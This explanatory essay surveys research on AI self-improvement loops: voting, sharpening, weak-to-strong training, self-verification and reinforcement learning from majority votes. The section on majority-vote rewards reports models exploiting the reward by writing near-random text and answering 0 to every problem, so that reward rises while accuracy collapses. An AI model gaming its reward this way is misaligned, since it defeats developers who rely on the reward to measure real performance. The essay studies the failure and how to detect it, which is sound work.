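$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{25-k}\approx 0.85.$$

With 101 attempts, the accuracy of the majority answer rises to about 98%. A student that learns the majority answer therefore makes far fewer mistakes than the teacher. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the right answer was already the teacher's most likely one.

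Voting can't remove errors that the teacher makes every time. If the teacher always gets 20% of the questions wrong because of a misconception and answers each of the others correctly 75% of the time, its overall accuracy is still 60%. But the majority answer from 25 attempts is now right on just under 80% of the questions, and more votes can't raise this above 80%.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) work out when a model trained to imitate several experts can beat the best of them. If the experts contribute equally, a perfect imitator reproduces the average of their answers. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best one. To do better, the model has to choose the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. A sampling temperature close to zero does this.

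Such a model can also combine what different experts know. Suppose each of three experts knows the answers to a different third of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Each scores 50%. A model that imitates all three assigns the right answer to every question a probability of 50%, and each wrong answer about 17%. It scores 50% if it samples from these probabilities, but 100% if it always gives the most probable answer.

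### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this with small transformers of 50 million parameters, trained on human games from the website Lichess, whose database had about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game character by character. The text included the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings, the board or the rules.

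The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set at three levels of strength. A model lost if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere Zhang and colleagues put the model trained on the weaker players at about 1450. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 would score about 93% against one rated 1000. These two models surpassed the players they had learned from only at low temperatures, and the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its players at all.

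To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed the moves in 100 games between the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. The next table gives Stockfish's assessment of the moves.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | One of its first five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
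| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points per position, but in some positions it was more than five. The model seems to have improved mainly by avoiding blunders at important moments. In a separate test, lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but that test didn't compare the models with the people they had learned from.

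Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to surpass its teachers because their mistakes varied less. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 isn't just random error. Consistent with this, moves varied least in the games with the highest rating limit. The researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred often, which excludes most of the middle game, and three models are too few to settle the question. They describe the improvement as "just denoising of errors" and not as evidence of new abstract reasoning.

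The experiment covered one round of training on human games. A second round would probably gain much less from the same method. At a temperature of 0.001, a model plays almost the same move every time it reaches a position, so its games contain few random errors to average out. Its remaining mistakes are consistent, and the next model would learn them as the majority choice.

### Sharpening what a model already prefers

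Sharpening means training a model to put more probability on the answers it already rates best. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use it in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* to explain how a model can improve without outside feedback. Sharpening makes hidden knowledge easier to use, though they agree that it can't create new information. A language model can easily calculate the probability of a finished answer, but no known method efficiently finds the most probable answer in every case.

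In the simplest method, the model generates several answers to each question, and developers train it on the one to which it gives the highest probability. A second method uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for probable answers and penalizes it for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible result is

$$\pi_{new}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{base}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta},$$

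where $\pi_{base}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. The next table applies this formula to a question with three possible answers.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Power | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

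Accuracy rises from 50% to 99.6% if A is right, but falls from 30% to 0.4% if B is right. If all three are equally good story endings, the model almost stops producing two of them. The same concentration of probability therefore causes both the improvement in accuracy and the loss of rare cases.

Now suppose the model gives these probabilities on every question, and A is right on 70% of them and B on the rest. Sharpening raises average accuracy from 44% to 70%, but no further. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so more rounds can't make B the most likely answer. In a real network, training on one question can affect the probabilities of answers to others and may change their order, but sharpening includes no check on whether such a change is an improvement.

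The limit also depends on how the model rates its answers. Suppose ten lines of reasoning lead to the right result, each with a probability of 4%, and one leads to a wrong result, with a probability of 10%. The rest of the probability is spread thinly over other results. Sharpening towards the most probable text would favour the wrong result, but a vote on the final results would favour the right one by 40% to 10%.

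Finding the model's favourite answer can take a lot of sampling. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty by

$$C_{cov}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{base}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable answer to question $x$. If this answer has a probability of one in a thousand, it appears about once in a thousand samples. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least almost in proportion to $C_{cov}$. This holds for any method that can only draw samples from the original model and look up their probabilities. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this cost.

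Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers was often more accurate than building one answer from the most probable token at each step. For some pairs of model and task, they then trained the model on answers chosen this way, which also improved its performance.

### What an outside verdict adds

An outside verdict can raise the probability of an answer that the model doesn't rank first. If an answer passes with probability $p$, learning whether it passed gives us on average

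$$h(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most one bit, when passing and failing are equally likely. A million verdicts can therefore add up to a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

The painter's birthday shows why the choice of questions matters. If we guess one date at a time, the first verdict gives us only about 0.03 bits of information, and we need 183 guesses on average. If we instead ask whether the birthday falls in one half of the remaining dates, each verdict gives us nearly one bit, and we need at most nine questions.

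Some verdicts are useful even though they add no information in the strict sense. A proof's validity follows from the proof and the rules of logic, so an observer with unlimited computing power wouldn't need a program to check it. A real model has limited computing power, and the program can catch errors that would otherwise build up over a long series of deductions. A laboratory test, by contrast, can add facts that no amount of calculation would produce. A faulty verifier can also add errors, because a filtered loop converges to its verifier's bias.

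*From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a survey of self-improvement methods, identifies the evaluator as the bottleneck in every category it covers. Training a model on its own output works when the answers are checkable, as in programming and mathematics, and degrades when they aren't. This fits the distinction between reordering a model's existing preferences and correcting them.

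### The strongest recent case for a ceiling

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that closed training loops can't lead to a singularity, in which AI systems improve themselves without limit or human help. It describes the training data in round $t$ as a mixture of the real distribution $P$ and the latest model's distribution $Q_t$:

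$$P'_t=\alpha_tP+(1-\alpha_t)Q_t.$$

The share $\alpha_t$ is new real data. An autonomous system must eventually rely on its own output, so the paper assumes that this share goes to zero. It follows the mean of the model's distribution,

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_t)\mu_t+\alpha_t\mu_P+\xi_t,$$

where $\mu_P$ is the true mean and $\xi_t$ the random error in each round. As long as $\alpha_t$ stays above some fixed level, the real data keep pulling the mean back towards the truth. As $\alpha_t$ goes to zero, the pull disappears, and the errors add up. The paper concludes that continuous contact with the real world is a permanent necessity and that a group of models training on one another's output will eventually fail as well.

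This argument also holds only if the random errors stay about the same size. Under Accumulate, the real share goes to zero too, but the error of an average stays bounded because the older data dilute each new random error. So a vanishing share of real data isn't enough to cause collapse. But a model can avoid collapse without improving, so the case for a ceiling rests mainly on the data-processing inequality.

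The paper applies the inequality to the process that generated the original data. A model that learns only by fitting observations can't gain more information about this process than the observations contain. This is correct, but it doesn't mean that today's models have extracted everything they could from their data. The work on limited computing power also shows that a model fitting a distribution can learn useful structure that the generating program doesn't explicitly contain.

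The paper exempts perfect verifiers, such as the rules of a game or a program that runs code. It argues that open-ended subjects have no such verifier, that a learned verifier would collapse along with the models, and that models would learn to exploit a fixed one. Exploitation is a real danger because errors that a verifier can't detect stay in the loop. But an imperfect verifier can still help, like the one that raised accuracy from 30% to 79% in the earlier example. Developers can also keep a learned verifier from collapsing with the models by training it on outside evidence and then leaving it unchanged, which preserves both its information and its biases.

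A revised version of the paper is more cautious. It compares language models with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In the paper's tests, none of 26 versions of existing language models met a basic requirement of this method. The paper accepts that a network could in principle learn a limited form of it, but training to predict the next token doesn't guarantee this. It also describes two recent systems, Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical, because they combine language models with symbolic computation. Its claim about self-improvement is much narrower than a ceiling on AI systems in general. It says that a proposed law or design has to survive a test whose result the model's beliefs don't determine.

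*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats model collapse as a limit that would apply even to a system that understood its own workings perfectly. That is true of missing facts, since such a system still couldn't work out the painter's birthday. But the paper describes collapse as a fall in the entropy of the training data, and lower entropy isn't always harmful. If a model gives a right and a wrong answer to a sum equally often, training that removes the wrong one lowers the entropy by one bit and doubles the accuracy. The paper also says that current self-improvement methods consistently stop making progress, but this doesn't prove that all closed loops must stop.

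### Which ceilings follow

A closed loop can't teach a model facts that the original data don't determine. Without new observations, a model won't learn the result of an experiment that nobody has done, however many rounds it runs, unless the result follows from what is already known. Loops that rely only on voting or sharpening are also limited on questions whose answers the data do determine. They can't correct mistakes that the first model makes consistently or rates above the correct answer, except by accident.

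The data-processing inequality doesn't imply that a closed loop can't exceed the first model's current ability. In mathematics, the axioms and rules of proof determine far more results than any model has worked out, and the loop can include a program that checks proofs from the start. The inequality doesn't limit how many of these results later models could find and learn. Progress depends on computing time and on whether the models can find the proofs at all.

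Many practical skills involve both kinds of question. A medical model might compare thousands of published trials and find an interaction between two drugs that doctors had missed. But to learn the side effects of a new drug, it would usually need results from people who had taken it.

A model may be unable to learn the answers even when the data determine them. Under rule 30, each starting row of cells completely determined the row the models had to predict, but training made no progress.

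## Experiments on training from a model's own or a weaker model's output

In some self-training experiments, a weak model labels data for a stronger one. In others, a model trains on its own answers, selected using an answer key, a vote or the model's own judgment. In many of these experiments, the model stops improving after two or three rounds, but in one it was still improving when the experiment ended after more than 80.

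### A strong model with a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small language models to train much larger ones. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used the small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels and called the resulting score the strong ceiling.

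Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, a PGR of 60%. A student that copied all of its teacher's mistakes would have a PGR of zero. The PGR can exceed 100% because the ceiling is only the result of one way of training.

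The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of adding intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | small gains |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | clear gains |
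| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, and almost never over 20% | no gain |

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. But the teachers had learned from correct labels, and the students had already learned a great deal from human text. Burns and colleagues therefore describe the teachers' labels as a way to elicit what the student already knows, not to teach it new abilities.

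The intermediate models were used to test bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for the next larger one. Each chain had two intermediate sizes between the first teacher and the final student, so it took three rounds of training. For example, four models might score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% if they trained on correct labels. If each step recovers half of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student would get with correct labels (a PGR of 50%), the students score 55%, 62.5% and 71%. A single step from the first model to the last, with the same PGR, gives only 65%. But if the small steps recover only 20% each, the chain ends at 60%, which is worse than the single step. The two methods break even when the small steps recover about 31% each.

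This fits the chess results, where PGR was high for small steps and low for large ones. In the other two settings, PGR stayed about the same or rose as the size gap grew, so there was less to gain from small steps.

The same arithmetic applies to a long chain. Each model has a ceiling, the score it would reach with correct labels. If each ceiling is one step above the last, and each student recovers a share $r$ of the gap between its teacher's score and its own ceiling, the students eventually trail their ceilings by $(1-r)/r$ steps. That is one step when $r$ is 50% and nine when it is 10%. The first teacher's weakness then doesn't limit the chain, because each student brings new ability from its own pretraining. This assumes that $r$ stays constant, which three rounds are too few to establish.

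More training on weak labels can make a student worse. With unlimited labels, it would eventually copy the teacher exactly. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks and 5 on human preferences, but finding that point requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried an extra loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like sharpening, it helps only if the student's confident answers are usually right.

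Later work has mostly supported these findings. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested several ways to improve weak-to-strong training, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that copies the teacher exactly has the same error as the teacher.

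Newer methods are therefore designed to select which weak labels to use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) estimates which questions the strong model can already answer and uses weak labels only for the others. Its teacher had 1.8 billion parameters and its student 14 billion. The teacher scored 79% to 84% and the ceiling was 90% to 93%, a gap of only about ten points. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates, before training begins, how far to trust the teacher, and its title describes the result as "near-lossless". It notes that earlier methods, including chains of several rounds, often need more than one teacher or repeated queries.

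### Training on answers that pass a check

An answer key gives a training loop much better information than a weak teacher does. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described a method called ReST-EM in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). In each round, the latest model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. The researchers kept solutions with the right final answer, or programs that passed the tests, up to ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. They then fine-tuned the original model on these solutions, rather than the model from the previous round.

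In mathematics, most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model, PaLM 2-L, scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. When Singh and colleagues instead trained it for a single round on three times as many generated solutions, it scored 40.3%, only 1.6 percentage points below its score after three rounds. Some of this difference may be chance, since they lacked the resources to repeat their runs.

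In programming, the second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, while accuracy on new problems levelled off or fell. Singh and colleagues suspect the model was overfitting to the small set of training problems. Accurate checks don't prevent overfitting, because they apply only to problems in the set.

When Singh and colleagues trained the model on exactly one solution per problem for about 5,000 problems, it still learned more from its own solutions than from human-written ones. They suggest this is because its own solutions were closer to the way it already wrote.

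### Sums longer than any in the labelled data

A model can keep improving from its own output for much longer if the problems get harder each round. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small transformer with 14 million parameters on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. The model wrote each sum with the last digit first, so each step needed only two digits and a carry. In every round, it solved 50,000 sums that were one digit longer than before, and the researchers added its answers to the training data without checking them. By about the 84th round, the model added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

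The loop worked because a model that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can usually add 17-digit numbers. It also kept all the earlier data, as in Accumulate. The labelled sums already determined the rule for longer ones, so the loop needed no new facts. It still depended on a program to supply new problems and on the researchers to decide how quickly to make them harder.

Addition is harder when digits are written in the usual order, because a carry from the last digit can change the first. The unfiltered loop started from sums of up to 10 digits and began to fail after a few rounds. Wrong answers were often too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. With this filter, the loop ran for 60 rounds and the model got over 98% of sums right for numbers of up to 70 digits. If errors are independent, that means fewer than about one wrong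 digit in 3,500. The filter relies on the researchers' knowledge of how long the right answers should be, but not on the answers themselves.

For multiplication, they trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. This raised the accuracy of the training data for five-digit by six-digit products from 31% to 93.3%. Separately trained models tend to make different mistakes, so agreement is good evidence that an answer is right. But agreement can also be rare. If each model independently got 31% of the problems right, at least four would be right on the same problem only about 3% of the time.

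With both filters, the loop extended near-perfect multiplication from five-digit to nine-digit numbers in 31 rounds. A faster schedule reached ten digits in 19 rounds, but the researchers planned it using accuracy on test problems. In mazes, voting also kept training working when unfiltered training failed, and was about as effective as a program that checked the paths.

Lee and colleagues call the usual failure an error avalanche. Training on wrong answers to problems of one length makes the model worse at the next length, so the next batch of training data contains more errors. When they added artificial errors to test this, the model tolerated a moderate number, and more after 20 rounds than after 5. Realistic errors, such as missing digits, did more damage than random numbers. The model also became less likely to correct sums it had previously got wrong, although it often continued to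 improve on longer ones.

Few real tasks have such a clear scale of difficulty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that how to define difficulty for natural language is an open question, and that their models wrote the answers but not the problems.

### When the model is its own judge

Without an answer key, a model can score its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this can help before any retraining. Their generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that the model approves of minus the accuracy of all its answers:

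$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy after selection}-\text{accuracy before selection}.$$

This isolates the value of the model's judgement. Retraining can raise a score for other reasons, such as teaching a model the answer format that a test expects. Song and colleagues found this effect in their first round.

The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from models of several families. The smallest models had no useful gap in mathematics, even when they solved some of the problems. With a suitable scoring method, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute.

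The gap depended a lot on the task. On factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, and keeping only the answers it approved raised this by less than one percentage point. A model that gets a fact wrong usually can't recognize the right answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, selection raised the share the same model solved from 8.8% to 25.8%. Checking a sudoku takes much less calculation than solving one, but selection helps only if the model can do the checking, and smaller models gained almost nothing.

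Song and colleagues then retrained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The gap also shrinks in the earlier selection example, from 34 percentage points to 9 and then 1, as selection leaves almost only undetectable errors.

They also used one model to judge another's answers. Better judges produced larger gaps, while better generators produced smaller ones because their errors were harder to spot. When a weak model judged a stronger one, selecting answers by its judgments didn't always improve accuracy. The fact that judging is usually easier than answering therefore doesn't guarantee that a weaker model can train a stronger successor.

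### Rewards from majority votes

Reinforcement learning updates a model after each small batch of answers, so the loop can run for hundreds of steps instead of a few rounds. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with no answer key and with the problems as the only outside input. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of one if its final answer matched the most common one and zero otherwise.

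At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems that it hadn't trained on. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. With the usual 16 problems per step, this happened before the model had seen every problem once. Training on one of the other sets led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the set.

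As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. All 32 solutions then agreed, so all earned the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, but they recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example. After 846 steps of training on science questions, a three-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. In both examples, the model could still do the reasoning, but training had taught it to answer without using the result.

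*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same problem in three Qwen models trained on mathematics, whose accuracy fell sharply under majority voting. Accuracy remained stable under the paper's own method, which also uses rephrased versions of the questions.

Voting can also fail in a less obvious way. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most likely answer, like sharpening, drives that answer's probability towards 1 even if it is wrong. This alone wouldn't make the model answer 0 to everything, but training on one question can also change the model's most common answer to another question.

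Lee and colleagues also used majority votes, but only to select training data from separately trained models. In reinforcement learning on majority votes, agreement is itself the goal, so training directly rewards any shortcut that produces it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when training without labels works, and cites evidence that some reported gains came from irrelevant rewards or from test questions already in the training data.

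### Problems that models write themselves

A model can also write the problems it trains on. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions and another tries to answer them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero ungrounded because the model supplies both the questions and the answers. The paper's alternative, R-Few, keeps this setup but adds human examples and chooses problems of medium difficulty.

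In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write short Python programs and inputs, then ran the programs to find the correct outputs. They could make three kinds of task from each program: predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. They also used Python to check the answers.

The part of the loop that proposes tasks earned a reward that depends on the solver's success rate $s$:

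$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1.\end{cases}$$

The proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right. This blocks the shortcut that ruined majority voting, because if every program returned 0, the solver would always succeed and the proposer would earn nothing. But a program that scrambles its input and returns a single bit could still earn the proposer 0.5, even if the solver has nothing to learn from it, because the solver can guess right half the time.

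Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved by 15.2 points in mathematics, although the loop trained it only on programs. Zhao and colleagues describe this as learning with zero data. The loop used no human collection of problems and answers, but the models had already been pretrained on large amounts of text and code.

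Later systems use other sources of feedback. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a model that writes its own research questions but relies on an external search system, which can supply facts the model never learned. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends self-generated training to models that also process images. An eight-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% in visual mathematics after three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising in the fifth and last round, so gains don't always end after two or three rounds.

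### New ability or easier access to old ability

A rising score may mean that a model can solve new problems or that it now solves old ones more reliably. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model answers problem $x$ correctly with probability $p_x$, then on average

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-p_x)^k\right].$$

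Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves the easier half of a set of problems 40% of the time and the harder half 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on the easier half to 90%. It also raises the rate to 20% on half of the harder problems, but lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Answers per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
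| 1 | 20.5% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 74% |
| 256 | 96% | 75% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but the base model solves more problems with 256. Yue and colleagues reported this kind of pattern in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026), they found that standard training with checked answers often raised pass@1 but not pass@k at large $k$, which it sometimes lowered. They took this as evidence that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't add new ones.

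One explanation is that the learning method can reinforce a correct solution only after the model has produced one. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a set of eight attempts will contain no correct solution 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the output more uniform and can remove rare solutions to hard ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that no method in this family can make progress if the base model can't generate any correct answers.

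Whether a language model can produce a given text is a matter of degree. A model that samples from all tokens gives almost any text some probability, perhaps one in a billion, and whether it ever produces that text depends on how many samples researchers have the compute to draw. According to the survey, other researchers argue that long enough training on new kinds of task can produce genuinely new solutions. The survey concludes that reinforcement learning mainly improves selection when the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour at the edge of the model's ability.

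*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. It tracked individual problems during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard method with checked answers. The model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But as training continued, it became unable to solve a larger number that the base model had been able to solve, so the gains did not show in the total.

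Luck may explain some of the newly solved problems. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and could succeed in the next 256 without having learned anything. A second experiment in the same study doesn't rely on picking out such problems. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both sets of test problems. Updating it on problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256, and the easier the training problems, the larger the decline. This suggests that the model lost rare solutions mainly because it kept training on problems it could already solve.

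The curriculum study also argues that standard training can exceed the base model's limit only if something first makes the hardest problems learnable. A teacher might start with simpler versions, much as Lee and colleagues lengthened their sums one digit at a time. Singh and colleagues found no trade-off. Their trained model beat the base model at every value of $k$ they report, with the largest advantage at $k=1$. They ran only a few rounds, limited the number of solutions per problem and restarted from the original model each time, all of which may have helped preserve variety.

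Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of reasoning because it counts lucky guesses. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 23% chance of getting at least one of 256 guesses right. A high score at large $k$ is convincing evidence of reasoning ability only if the reasoning is also correct.

### Lost answers and exploited rewards

Several of these declines resemble tail loss. In Song and colleagues' experiments, pass@k rose over the rounds for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to recognize rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with an answer key can also lose rare solutions, even though it never rewards a wrong answer.

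Under majority voting, the model collapses mainly because it learns to earn a faulty reward without solving the problem, not because its samples lacked rare answers.

| Loop | Signal from outside | When it went wrong | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, programming | program tests | second round | overfitting to the training problems |
| Lee and colleagues, ordinary addition without a filter | correct answers to shorter sums | after a few rounds | errors passed on to longer sums |
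| Song and colleagues, mathematics | problems and a few examples | gap near zero after two or three rounds | loss of rare correct answers |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | answer key | later in training | loss of rare correct answers |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | problems only | after 400 to 600 steps | exploitation of the reward |

The categories can overlap. When voting drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to one, rare answers disappear because the model is rewarded for agreement. But the remedies differ. Keeping earlier solutions in the training data, or training less on problems the model already solves, could protect rare answers. Neither would stop the model from being rewarded for answering 0. A reliable answer key would remove that incentive, but the model could still lose less common ways of reaching the right answer.

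Developers can detect the two problems with different measurements. If rare solutions are disappearing, pass@k falls at large $k$ even while accuracy on single attempts improves. If the model is exploiting its reward, the reward rises while accuracy falls on problems with known answers. Developers therefore need some answers from outside the model to detect this, even if they don't train on them.
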